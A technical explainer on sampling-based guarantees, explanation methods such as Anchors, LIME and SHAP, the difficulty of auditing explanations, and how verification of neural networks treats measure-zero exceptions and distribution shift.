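With ε at 0.001, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in ten billion raises the number of draws from 2,995 to about 23,000, which is less than eight times as many. Lowering ε by the same factor of 500 million, to 0.000000000002, while keeping δ at 0.05 would take about 1.5 trillion draws. Showing that failures are very rare therefore takes far more draws than becoming almost certain that the sample was not misleading. Samari and colleagues point out that no finite sample can bring ε to zero, so rare but critical violations remain possible.

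### Claims chosen after seeing the sample

Everything so far assumes that the analyst fixed the claim before drawing the sample. To show with 95% confidence that one rule is right at least 95% of the time, the analyst needs 59 draws with no errors, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. But suppose the analyst tests 100 rules, each on its own 59 draws, and every rule is right slightly less than 95% of the time. Each rule has nearly a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 99%. If the analyst reports only a rule that passed, the 95% confidence claim is not justified.

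The standard remedies are to choose the rule on one sample and test it on a fresh one, which takes another 59 draws, or to divide δ by the number of candidates. Dividing δ works because the chance that any bad rule passes is at most the sum of the bad rules' separate chances of passing. It raises the requirement from 59 clean draws per rule to 149 for 100 candidates and 328 for a million. The correction is therefore practical even for a very large search, as long as the analyst counts all the candidates.

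The possible claims can't be counted if the analyst adjusts a number continuously to fit the sample. Take n draws from the small network and let m be the smallest output among them. The claim "the output is at least m" fits every draw by construction. For 1,000 draws, m will be below about 0.0015 in 95% of samples. But m will be above zero with probability 1, and the output on the diagonal is 0, so the claim is false as a statement about all inputs.

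The claim fails on more than a share ε of inputs only if all n draws missed the lowest-scoring share ε, which has probability (1 − ε)^n. The formula is the same for a claim fixed in advance, so fitting this one number does not weaken the statistical guarantee.

The scenario approach, which Samari and colleagues review, extends this to claims with several adjustable numbers. It replaces a condition on infinitely many inputs with the same condition on n random ones (the scenarios), then finds the numbers that satisfy it best. If the condition is convex in those numbers, which roughly means that averaging two acceptable choices gives another acceptable choice, a solution with v + 1 fitted numbers has the PAC guarantee above once

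Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n − i) ≤ δ, summing over i from 0 to v

The left side is the exact binomial formula again, with v in place of the number of failures. Each fitted number after the first therefore raises the required number of draws by as much as one more observed failure would. With ε at 0.001 and δ at 0.05, one fitted number requires 2,995 draws, two require about 4,700 and ten about 15,700.

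If the sample is fresh, this count excludes the neural network's own parameters, because they were fixed before the sample was drawn. Training data are not fresh in this sense, so a network with thousands of parameters may make no errors on its training set only because it has fitted that set.

### How Anchors and LIME use samples

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a system that searches a large set of rules and tests them by sampling. An anchor is an if-then rule that explains one prediction. For the review "This movie is not bad", which a model labelled positive, the anchor is that the words "not" and "bad" are both present.

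To test a rule, the system generates variants of the original input from a perturbation distribution. Variants that satisfy the rule keep the parts it names and change others:

- In text, random words of the same part of speech can replace the other words, with similar words more likely.
- In a table of data, the other values come together from a row of a validation dataset.
- In an image, another picture covers everything outside the chosen patches.

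The precision of a rule is the probability that a variant satisfying the rule gets the same prediction as the original. Its coverage is the probability that a variant drawn without regard to the rule happens to satisfy it. Anchors looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is at least 0.95, with confidence 1 − δ. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
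2. Form candidates by adding one more condition that the original input meets.
3. Estimate the candidates' precision by sampling, and keep the ten that appear best.
4. Record any candidate whose lower confidence bound on precision is above 0.95.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the surviving candidates, dropping those whose coverage is already below that of the best recorded rule.

Step 3 could waste many runs on poor candidates, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate is a machine, and each run of the model on a variant is a pull that returns 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, which keeps only one candidate, the algorithm (KL-LUCB) repeatedly samples the candidate with the best average so far and whichever other candidate has the highest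 upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the first's lower bound. The 0.1 tolerance affects only which candidates survive, and the final rule must still meet the 0.95 threshold.

*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents an earlier version of the system, which compared candidates with Hoeffding bounds. KL-LUCB uses bounds that are much tighter for precisions near 1. For a clean sample, they have the same form as the exact bound 1 − δ^(1/n).

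KL-LUCB also corrects for choosing among candidates. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) gives the term that sets the width of its confidence bounds. This term grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and of the number of draws so far. But the correction may not cover the whole search. In the pseudocode for Anchors, every round allows the same chance of error, δ = 0.05, so the total chance of error could be as high as 20% over four rounds.

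The preference for coverage makes exceptions more likely. An example is the small network's label "far apart" (output above 0.5) at (0.1, 0.9), now with uniform draws. The rule "x1 is at most 0.2 and x2 is at least 0.8" covers 4% of the square and has no exceptions, because the output is always at least 0.6. The rule "x1 is at most 0.3 and x2 is at least 0.75" covers 7.5%, with a precision of 98.3%. Anchors would choose the second rule over the first, although it fails at points such as (0.29, 0.76). This is intended, but a reader who takes the anchor for a guarantee will be wrong about those points.

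An analyst can set a higher precision target, but sampling cannot provide certainty. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module*, which documents one version of the software, lists a default target precision of 1.0 with a margin of 0.05 around it. Some margin is unavoidable because a lower confidence bound from a finite sample never reaches 1.

The precision is also measured on the perturbation distribution, which can be very different from the inputs the system will receive. To explain why a network recognised a beagle, Anchors pasted parts of the dog onto unrelated pictures, a distribution that Ribeiro and colleagues call "quite unrealistic". The resulting 95% applies to those composites, and we can infer little from it about how often the network would recognise a beagle in real photographs.

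LIME, an earlier method by the same three researchers (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016), randomly removes parts of the input, such as words or image patches, and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. LIME has no ε or δ, and Knab, Marton and colleagues report in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) that repeating the procedure on the same input can change the explanation considerably.

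### Checking explanations from outside

Anchors can test a rule easily because it generates its own inputs and runs the model on them, which people affected by a model's decisions usually can't do. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a company that screens job applicants with a model and might doctor its explanations to look fair. An auditor, or a group of applicants who pool their information, sees only n random applicants, with the decision and explanation each received.

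Each explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. In an anchor, for example, the region is a box and the classifier always gives the same label. The local loss is the share of applicants in the region for whom the simple classifier and the model disagree. The auditor wants to know how many explanations are bad, meaning their local loss is at least some threshold γ.

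To check an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall in its region. If the region has probability λ, a sample of n applicants contains about nλ of them, so the required sample grows in proportion to 1/λ. If λ is 0.001, the auditor would need to sample about 59,000 applicants to find the 59 needed to confirm that one rule is right 95% of the time.

One might hope to get around this by pooling weak evidence from many regions, but a simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose that in one company every explanation has a local loss of 10%, while in another half of them have a loss of 0 and half a loss of 20%. If γ is 15%, none of the first company's explanations are bad and half of the second's are. An auditor who sees only one other applicant per region will find about 10% disagreement in both companies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models for which even several applicants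 per region reveal nothing. They prove that for every auditing method there is a model and a set of explanations on which it gives an inaccurate answer with probability at least 1/3, whenever

n ≤ c0 / (ε λ^(1 − c1ε))

Here ε is the larger of two error tolerances, one for the threshold γ and one for the estimated share of bad explanations. λ is the probability of the smallest region, and c0 and c1 are constants. For small ε, the expression is close to a constant divided by ελ.

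They also give a method that works with enough data. It splits the sample in two and uses one half to check the explanations in the other. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it needs about

1/ε2² + 1/(λγ²ε1²)

applicants, where ε1 is the tolerance on γ and ε2 the tolerance on the share. The dependence on λ is again about 1/λ, so small regions really are the main obstacle.

The impossibility result assumes that both tolerances are below 1/48, γ is below 1/3, and λ is smaller than ε2². It also assumes that, at every point, at least one feature has probability zero of taking exactly its value there, as a continuous measurement such as weight does. This excludes purely categorical data, where each possible applicant has a positive probability, so a region around a real applicant cannot be arbitrarily improbable. The result is also a worst case. It shows that no auditing method works for every company,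 but a particular company's explanations may be much easier to check.

The size of the regions in practice is therefore crucial. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse data that lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with one label on the middle sphere and the other label on the inner and outer ones. If an explanation of a point on the outer sphere uses a linear classifier inside a ball, either it is wrong on at least 1/6 of its region or the region has a probability of at most 3^(1 − d). That bound is about 1 in 20,000 for ten dimensions and below 10^−373 for 784. So the chance of landing in the region can shrink exponentially with the dimension, even though the number of draws needed inside the region does not depend on it.

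For real images, they argue that the regions must be tiny because a map of the important pixels in one picture would be useless for almost any other. This is plausible, but they do not measure the regions. They consider Anchors auditable on tables with few columns, where its rules often cover a useful share of the data. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests on three such datasets, average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%.

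The obstacle would mostly disappear if the auditor could run the model on new inputs. Then 59 draws from inside a region, with no mismatches, would be enough to check an anchor at 95% precision in any number of dimensions. The auditor would still need a way to generate realistic inputs there, since finding each one in ordinary data takes about 1/λ draws. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing complex models requires a third party with more access, such as to the model's parameters or training data. Even then, they consider a passed audit necessary but not sufficient for trust, because an explanation can match the model throughout its region and still mislead in some other way.

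## Why are sets of measure zero left out of explanations?

Suppose a safety rule requires a car to stay more than 10 cm from obstacles, and the car's controller sometimes lets the distance fall to exactly 10 cm but never lower. A formal check will report a violation, but the same controller passes if the rule requires at least 10 cm. Bayani and Mitsch give this as an example of a distinction that may be irrelevant in practice. They argue that a system is safe if it misbehaves only on a measure-zero set, even though a formal method that ignores probability cannot prove it. Their argument depends on inputs in real use almost never falling in such a set, which is often but not always true.

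### Where the exceptions come from

The car fails the first rule because "more than" is a strict inequality, which excludes exactly 10 cm. The inputs that put the car at exactly 10 cm typically form a thin surface in the space of all inputs, just as the inputs where the small network outputs exactly 0 form the diagonal of the unit square. Claim A, that the output is positive, is false only on that diagonal, so the weaker claim that the output is never negative is true.

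Ties between classes cause the same problem. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) defines robustness as the correct class having the highest score at every input in a region. This definition is ambiguous where two classes share the highest score. If we read the small network's two units as scores for "x1 is larger" and "x2 is larger", both scores are 0 on the diagonal, so the classes tie.

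Verification tools need a definite rule for ties, and the problem file provides it by defining what counts as a counterexample. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard language for these files. In its sample file, a counterexample is an input for which the first output is less than or equal to the second. If the outputs are class scores, a tie refutes the claim that the first class wins.

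ReLU units also have a kink where their input is 0, because the slope changes there from 0 to 1. In the small network, the slope of the output with respect to x1 is 1 where x1 is larger and −1 where it is smaller. The slope does not exist on the diagonal, so the statement "the slope is always 1 or −1" is false there. Common software takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so at (0.5, 0.5) it computes a slope of 0 for both inputs, as if neither mattered.

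Cutting the inputs into boxes adds more exceptions. Boxes that include their edges share them with their neighbours, so one bad point can block a proof for several boxes. On the 100 × 100 grid, claim A stayed undecided on 298 squares. For 198 of them, the only obstacle to a proof is a single point of the diagonal, at a corner of the square.

### What a user can ask Fanoos

Fanoos lets the user choose whether such points should count. Bayani and Mitsch posted the first version of their paper in June 2020, and it appeared at VMCAI, a conference on program verification, in 2022. To set the system up, someone supplies a bounded range for every input and a library of predicates, which are named conditions such as "move at high speed" or "close to target position". Users then join predicates with "and" and "or" to form questions of three types:

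| Question | The user's condition is about | The answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| When do you …? | Outputs | Inputs |
| What do you do when …? | Inputs | Outputs |
| What are the circumstances in which …? | Inputs, outputs or both | Both |

Adding "usually" to a question makes Fanoos answer it by sampling instead of proof. Proof requires predicates written as formulas that a solver can reason about, while sampling only requires that the program can evaluate each predicate at a given point.

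The formal answers are universal claims. If the answer to "When do you move at high speed?" is "when far from the target", then the system is guaranteed to be far from the target whenever it moves at high speed. A reader might instead take the answer to mean that the system moves at high speed whenever it is far from the target, but this is not guaranteed. Bayani and Mitsch call their answers conservative because the answers may cover additional situations but never leave out a relevant one.

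### How the search treats a thin set

To answer a question, Fanoos first looks for all the boxes of inputs that might be relevant:

1. Cut the range of every input in half, which gives 2^d starting boxes for d inputs.
2. Compute a box that contains all the outputs for each input box, using interval propagation if the system is a neural network.
3. Discard the input box if no combination of a point in it and a point in its output box meets the user's condition.
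4. Keep the box if its longest side, relative to the full range of that input, is no longer than a limit set by the user.
5. Otherwise cut the longest side into two pieces (with probability 0.8) or three (with probability 0.2), and return to step 2 with each piece.

For a formal question, Fanoos discards a box at step 3 only when a solver proves that nothing in it qualifies. If the solver proves that everything in the box qualifies, Fanoos cuts it down to the size limit without further checks. For a "usually" question, Fanoos uses random draws instead of the solver at step 3 and discards the box if no draw meets the condition. The draws are uniform over the box by default, though Bayani and Mitsch mention user-supplied distributions as a possible modification.

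Suppose, for example, that a user asks about the small network, "When is the output at least 0.5?", with a size limit of 1/8, and for simplicity that every cut is in half. The smallest boxes are then the 64 squares of an 8 × 8 grid. The formal search keeps 30 of them. In ten of these, the output reaches 0.5 at one corner and is lower everywhere else. A random draw will almost surely miss that corner, so the "usually" search keeps only the other 20 squares.

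### From boxes to a description

Fanoos next searches for predicates that describe the boxes it has kept. For a formal question, a predicate has to be true throughout a box. Fanoos first tests it on random points, because that is quick, and then uses the solver to try to prove it. For a "usually" question, the predicate only has to be true at every sampled point.

Suppose the library for the small network contains two predicates, "the inputs differ by more than 3/8" and "the inputs differ by at least 1/4". The "usually" version can describe all 20 of its squares with the first. The solver rejects that predicate for the formal version because some of those 20 squares have a corner where the inputs differ by exactly 3/8. The predicate also fails over half the area of each of the ten extra squares, where the inputs differ by less than 3/8. The formal answer is therefore the weaker "at least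 1/4".

The stronger description is true of every input the user asked about, because an output of at least 0.5 means the inputs differ by at least 0.5. The formal version cannot use it because its descriptions have to hold for whole boxes, including boxes it kept because of one corner. Bayani and Mitsch call this kind of effect "noise" and say that earlier methods for extracting faithful descriptions from networks had not explored removing it.

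Real libraries contain many overlapping predicates, so Fanoos has to choose among them. For each box, it tests the valid predicates on points further and further outside the box, and shortlists those that become false soonest, since they fit the box most closely. If none of them becomes false, it usually adds a new predicate that lists the box's numerical ranges. It then builds a covering greedily, because finding the smallest one would generally take far too long. At each step it adds the predicate that describes the most boxes in terms of variables not yet covered in those boxes. A second greedy pass removes predicates that others have made redundant. Finally, Fanoos uses "and" to join predicates that apply to the same boxes, and lists the resulting descriptions as alternatives.

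Each line of the answer has two numbers in front of it. In one of Bayani and Mitsch's examples, the system is a controller that balances a two-part pole on a moving cart, and the user asks when it usually outputs a low torque together with a high estimate of how well things are going. The first line of the answer is that the cart's position is near normal levels, and its numbers are 0.46 and 0.61. The description covers about 61% of the total volume of the boxes and is the only description for 46% of the total. Fanoos does not calculate the share of normal cart positions at which the controller behaves this way, though the 61% is easily mistaken for it.

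Users can ask Fanoos for a less abstract answer if the first is too vague, or a more abstract one if it is too detailed. Fanoos then changes its settings, often the size limit for boxes, and usually repeats the search. In the pole example, a request for less abstraction lengthened the answer from 6 lines to 18, the first of which combined six conditions. For another question, a request for more abstraction shortened the answer from 32 lines to 3. Users can also return to an earlier answer or ban a predicate they find unhelpful.

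### "At least once" and "most of the time"

In Bayani and Mitsch's table of question types, "usually" means that the user's condition is "true at least once via statistical sampling". This is much weaker than the everyday meaning, which is something like "most of the time". The pseudocode in the paper's appendix matches the table's definition, since it keeps a box after one successful draw, regardless of what share of the draws succeed.

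Suppose the condition holds in 1% of a box. Fanoos will keep the box 63% of the time with 100 draws, and almost always with 1,000. Taking more samples therefore makes a "usually" answer include more unusual cases. As the number of draws grows, "usually" comes to mean "with a probability above zero", which excludes only measure-zero sets.

With few draws, though, the search can lose much more than measure-zero sets. The pole controller has seven inputs, so the search begins with 2^7 = 128 boxes. Suppose a user asks what the controller usually does in a situation that spans half the width of one starting box in each of the seven dimensions. The situation fills (1/2)^7 = 1/128 of that box, so 100 uniform draws all miss it 46% of the time. Fanoos would then discard the whole box at the first step, including the situation the user asked about.

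As written, the pseudocode also tests combinations of inputs and outputs that the system may never produce, because it draws from the input box paired with the output box, which is an over-approximation. The earlier question about outputs of at least 0.5 in the small network shows the effect when the size limit is 1/2. The square where both inputs are at most 0.5 has an output box of [0, 1], so half of the draws meet the condition, but the network's output reaches 0.5 at only two corners of that square. Fanoos would keep all four quarters of the unit square, and its description would have to cover every possible input, although the output is at least 0.5 on only 25% of them.

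A version that meant "most of the time" would have to run the system on the sampled inputs and check that the condition holds for more than half of those that fit the description. It would also need a distribution that reflects how people use the system. The range of inputs for the pole controller started from the middle 90% of values in simulated runs, but Bayani and Mitsch deliberately widened it to include rare inputs and some that may never have occurred in training. Uniform draws from boxes in that range don't show how the controller typically behaves in operation.

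### What the experiments measured

Bayani and Mitsch tested Fanoos on the pole controller and on a polynomial regression model that predicts three measures of a computer's activity, including CPU usage, from five others. They ran over 130 interactions, which produced several hundred answers. The questions were random, and a script took the place of the user. After the first answer, the script asked for less abstraction and then more, or the reverse.

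The median changes after each request were:

| Change in the answer | CPU model, less abstract | CPU model, more abstract | Pole controller, less abstract | Pole controller, more abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes found | +8,417.5 | −8,678 | +2 | −16 |
| Alternatives listed | +7 | −7.5 | +2 | −2.5 |
| Different named predicates | +1 | −1 | +1 | −4.5 |
| Lists of numerical ranges | +2 | −2 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
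| Uses of less abstract terms | +20 | −21.5 | +68.5 | −86 |
| Uses of more abstract terms | +3 | −3 | +24 | −20 |

All the structural measures moved in the intended direction. Some of this is nearly automatic, because Fanoos often responds to a request for more abstraction by allowing larger boxes, so it needs fewer of them. The term counts are better evidence, because Fanoos had no access to the labels that Bayani and Mitsch assigned, by intuition, to mark predicates as more or less abstract. Requests for less abstraction made the answers longer, which increased the use of both kinds of term, but the less abstract kind increased much more.

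The experiments did not test whether leaving out measure-zero sets helps. The script chose question types at random, including "usually" questions, but the published medians combine these with formal questions. Bayani and Mitsch did not measure whether "usually" answers were shorter, more accurate or more trusted than formal ones, and no human users took part. The case for leaving out these sets therefore rests on the argument about the 10 cm rule, which seems sound for that rule.

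### Changing the inequality

Sampling removes the exceptions but does not provide a proof. If the exceptions lie only on a boundary, changing "more than" to "at least" keeps the proof.

This form of claim suits solvers. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) expresses a property as a function of the output that is negative wherever the property fails. The property holds for every input if and only if the function's minimum is not negative. For the car, the function could be the distance minus 10 cm. Its minimum is 0, so the "at least" rule holds and the "more than" rule does not.

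For a classifier, the equivalent change is to count an input as a counterexample only if a rival class scores strictly higher. The language that Roy and colleagues define can express both versions. The solver now has to solve a strict inequality, which linear programs do not handle directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) deals with this by adding a nonnegative variable δ to every strict inequality. For instance, to check whether the small network's output is ever below 0, a solver can search for the input that allows the largest δ while keeping the output plus δ at most 0. The largest possible δ here is 0, so the output is never below 0.

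However, the new claim can be much weaker than the old one. Hardly anyone would mind this for the 10 cm rule, but claim A loses most of its content, because "the output is not negative" is also true of a network that outputs 0 for every input.

### Allowing a margin

Another option is to allow a small numerical error. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) presents an algorithm that takes a claim and a margin δ, and returns either that the claim is true or that a version made slightly harder by δ is false. For example, if the claim requires some quantity to be above 0, the harder version requires it to be above δ.

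No algorithm can exactly decide every claim involving functions such as sine. If a margin is allowed, Gao and colleagues' algorithm always finishes, as long as each variable has a bounded range. The answer "true" is still exact, but the other answer is approximate. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) applies the idea to safety checks, in which a solver determines either that a system is safe up to some number of steps or that a small perturbation would make it unsafe.

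If a claim is true with no room to spare, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either. For the small network, "the output is not negative" is true, but the harder version, "the output is at least δ", fails on the diagonal. The user can get a definite answer by weakening the claim slightly. With δ = 0.0005, the algorithm must return "true" for the claim that the output is at least −0.001, because the harder version, at least −0.0005, is also true. In the same way, a car that never comes closer than 10 cm satisfies a 9.9 cm rule with room to spare.

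The margin can also apply to the inputs. "Whenever the inputs differ by at least 0.001, the output is at least 0.001" is true without exception and much more informative than "not negative". It leaves out a band around the diagonal with an area of about 0.002. The band's measure is small but not zero, so the statement excludes inputs that will sometimes occur, but the reader knows exactly which ones.

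Margins cause confusion when people apply different ones to the same problem. The organisers of VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. When Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results both with no tolerance and with a tolerance of one millionth, the tools in fifth and sixth place swapped positions. The organisers allowed no tolerance in 2026, but the verdict on a borderline input can still depend on the software and hardware that run the network, because different systems round numbers differently.

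### Saying where the exceptions are

The remaining remedy is to state that the claim holds "almost everywhere" and prove it. For claim A, one can be more specific and say that the output is positive except where x1 = x2. This keeps the strict inequality and needs no margin.

For a ReLU network, the extra variable δ can also show whether the exceptions have measure zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and the inputs that violate a claim form a region bounded by linear inequalities. Now require every inequality to hold with δ to spare. If the largest possible δ is 0, the region has no interior, so it has measure zero. In the half of the square where x1 is at least x2, the violations of claim A satisfy

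x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0

With a margin of δ, x1 − x2 would have to be at least δ and at most −δ, which is possible only if δ is 0. The other half works the same way. A network has finitely many on/off patterns, so if the violations have measure zero under each pattern, they have measure zero overall. For large networks, though, the number of patterns is an obstacle, as it is in exact verification.

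Inequalities that are true for all inputs, such as 0 ≤ 0, must be removed first because they never hold strictly. This matters for a network like ReLU(x1 − 0.5), which outputs exactly 0 on half of the unit square. The claim that its output is positive has the same form as claim A, and ties and kinks can also fill whole regions when units are off. An exact equality such as "output = 0" therefore does not always pick out a measure-zero set.

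## When does leaving out a set of measure zero mislead?

Bayani and Mitsch's argument for ignoring sets of measure zero works only if inputs in use almost surely avoid them. But a set has measure zero only relative to some measure, and the measure used in testing, often area or volume, can be very different from the distribution of inputs in use. Suppose x1 and x2 in the small network are readings from two sensors that measure the same distance, so the output |x1 − x2| is their disagreement. If both sensors work perfectly, every input lies on the diagonal. Claim A, that the output is positive, then has probability 0 in use, even though it has probability 1 under uniform draws.

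### From the test distribution to the distribution in use

Let P be the test distribution and Q the distribution in use. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every set with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. If this fails, some set has positive probability under Q, but samples from P will almost surely never land in it.

When Q is absolutely continuous, there is a density ratio w(x), which gives how many times likelier inputs near x are in use than in testing. The probability of a set A in use is the integral of w over A. If P(A) = 0, the integral is 0 whatever w is. If w is never more than r, then

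Q(A) = ∫_A w dP ≤ ∫_A r dP = r · P(A)

So a set with probability p in testing has probability at most r · p in use.

Suppose the two sensors are slightly noisy, and the inputs in use are uniform over the band where the readings differ by at most 0.1. The band has area 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so r is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. Claim B, that the output is at least 0.0001, fails on 0.02% of uniform draws from the square and on about 0.1% of inputs in use. With better sensors, whose readings differ by at most 0.001, r is about 500 and claim B fails on about 10% of inputs in use. Claim A fails with probability zero for any band of positive width, but it always fails if the inputs in use all lie exactly on the diagonal.

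The ratio r also limits what we can conclude from a sample with no failures. If 1,000 uniform draws produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. The bound for inputs in use is r times as large, which is 1.6% when r = 5.3. When r = 500, it exceeds 100% and is useless.

Absolute continuity does not guarantee that r is finite. If test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, but inputs in use are the squares of such numbers, the interval from 0 to p has probability p in testing and √p in use. An interval with probability one in a million in testing therefore has probability one in a thousand in use. Sets of measure zero are still safe to ignore in this example, but sets that are rare in testing are not, because they can be much more common in use.

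The ratio can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If each of ten independent inputs has values twice as likely in use as in testing, r is 2^10 = 1,024. For 784 inputs, it is about 10^236. The bound is therefore most helpful when there are few inputs or the test distribution is close to the real one.

### When all real inputs lie on a thin surface

Exact relationships between inputs are common, and two sensors that always agree are an extreme case. Suppose a loan model receives an applicant's debt, income and debt-to-income ratio. The first two determine the third, so all real applicants lie on a surface with zero volume. Researchers often assume something similar about photographs, because most combinations of pixel values look like noise. They call the thin region that contains realistic inputs the data manifold. When real inputs occupy zero volume, a model could be wrong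 on all of them and still be right almost everywhere by volume.

Some explanation methods run the model on inputs away from this surface. SHAP, one of the most widely used, divides a prediction among the input features. For two features, the first one's share is

Φ1 = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Here v(J) is the model's average output when the features in J keep their actual values and the remaining features come from the data. The common "interventional" version draws the remaining features independently of those in J, so it can combine one sensor's reading with an unrelated reading from the other.

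Two models could use the agreeing sensors' readings, x1 and x2, which are uniform between 0 and 1. The first model outputs 0.4 if x1 is below 0.5 and −0.4 otherwise. The second applies the same rule to x2. The models give the same output on every real input because x1 always equals x2. But at (0.2, 0.2), SHAP assigns the whole 0.4 to x1 for the first model and to x2 for the second.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions on the sample that the original prediction left open. If the data lie uniformly on the diagonal of the unit square, SHAP is "fully uninformative" about models that are constant on each cell of a grid and have an average output of zero. If the data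 instead have positive density over the whole square, SHAP is informative about grid models.

The definition ignores sets of probability zero, which is sometimes the right choice. A decision tree has slope zero almost everywhere, so learning that the slope is zero at one point rules out only trees with a cut exactly through that point. The user learns nothing from this about the predictions on a random sample.

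SHAP correctly shows that the two sensor models use different sensors, which will matter a great deal if one sensor breaks. But the difference between their explanations doesn't mean that the models behave differently on real inputs.

This mismatch can mislead bias audits. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, found that LIME's altered inputs were distributed very differently from real records. Using data about criminal justice, crime rates and credit, they showed that a model could discriminate by race or gender on real inputs but behave differently on the altered ones, so that its explanations pointed to harmless features.

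Later methods try to keep the altered inputs realistic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this the "principled fix", but notes that it requires an additional model, which also has to be validated. One such method uses a classifier to exclude unrealistic inputs, and *RelShap* (2026) warns that the explanations may then depend on the classifier's quality. Users also may not prefer the realistic versions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version of SHAP that draws every missing feature independently, which worsens the problem of unrealistic inputs.

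### Saturated sensors, controllers and deliberate choices

Real inputs can also pile up on exact values. Suppose two sensors measure independent distances, each uniform between 0 and 1.25, but neither sensor can report more than 1. Each reads exactly 1 in 20% of cases. The inputs in use then divide as follows:

| Part of the unit square | Area | Probability in use |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | 1 | 64% |
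| The edges x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, without their shared corner | 0 | 32% |
| The corner (1, 1) | 0 | 4% |

The corner is a point mass, a single point with positive probability. It lies on the diagonal, so claim A fails in 4% of uses. Sensors stuck at 0 and databases that record missing values as 0 have the same effect.

Let s be the probability in use of the parts that P gives probability zero, and let r bound the density ratio on the rest. Then

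Q(A) ≤ s + r · P(A)

With the saturated sensors, s is 36%, so no number of uniform draws from the square can bring the bound below 36%. The analyst can fix this by testing the corner and the edges separately. One run is enough for the corner, and the analyst can sample each edge by holding one input at 1 and drawing the other.

Controllers create this problem because they are designed to push a system towards particular states. Suppose a car must stay at least 10 cm from obstacles and is told to park as close to them as possible. It will spend much of its time at exactly 10 cm, a distance with probability zero under any smooth distribution. Leaving out that distance hardly matters for the distance rule, but it would matter if the car's behaviour changed abruptly there. This could happen if "brake" and "continue" had equal scores at 10 cm and the software broke ties by picking whichever came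 first in a list.

Claim B can fail even if the controller never reaches the boundary. Suppose x1 is a target position, x2 is the actual position, and the controller halves the gap between them every second, starting from 0.5. The gap is below 0.0001 after 13 seconds, and claim B fails from then on. The system therefore spends nearly all its time in a set that uniform sampling hits once in 5,000 draws.

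People can also choose their inputs. If loan applicants learn that the model refuses incomes below $30,000, some may report exactly $30,000. Publishing an explanation can therefore shift the inputs away from the distribution used to test it. An attacker can submit the same failing input every time, which puts all of Q on one point. No density ratio measured beforehand covers that case, so a system exposed to attackers needs a universal claim, with any exceptions stated.

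### Finite precision gives thin sets a size

Digital inputs take only finitely many values. An 8-bit sensor reports one of 256 values, which might be 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 1. Two such sensors have 65,536 possible pairs of readings, and 256 of these lie on the diagonal, where the two readings are equal. If every pair is equally likely, claim A fails with probability 1/256, or about 0.4%, and a random sample of 1,000 pairs has a 98% chance of including a counterexample. Claim B fails on exactly the same pairs, because two different readings differ by at least 1/255. With 16-bit readings, the probability of failure falls to 1/65,536.

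Whether a thin set gains or loses probability depends on the encoding. The shifted network |x1 − x2 − 1/3| outputs 0 on the line x1 − x2 = 1/3. If readings have the form k/255, 171 of the 65,536 pairs lie on that line, because 1/3 is 85/255, but if readings have the form k/256, no pairs lie on it.

A theorem that holds "almost everywhere" could still fail on every input a computer can receive, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, and any finite set has measure zero among the real numbers. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) give an example in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*. They construct a program that adds a constant to its input, so its true slope is 1, but automatic differentiation, the standard way for software to calculate slopes, gives the wrong slope at every number the computer can represent.

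Ordinary networks do much better. Lee and colleagues study slopes with respect to a network's parameters, which training uses. They prove that if every unit has its own bias (an adjustable constant added to its sum), the software computes the slope correctly wherever it exists. At most a fraction n/|M| of parameter settings have no slope, where n is the total number of kinks in the activation functions and |M| is the number of values a parameter can take. For a network with a million ReLU units and 32-bit parameters, this bound is about 0.02%. With 16-bit parameters, the bound is uninformative because it is above 1.

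Training does not choose parameters uniformly, though, and it runs the network on many inputs. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) measures how often kinks matter in practice. Software can defensibly assign ReLU any slope from 0 to 1 at 0. In exact arithmetic, the choice affects training with probability zero.

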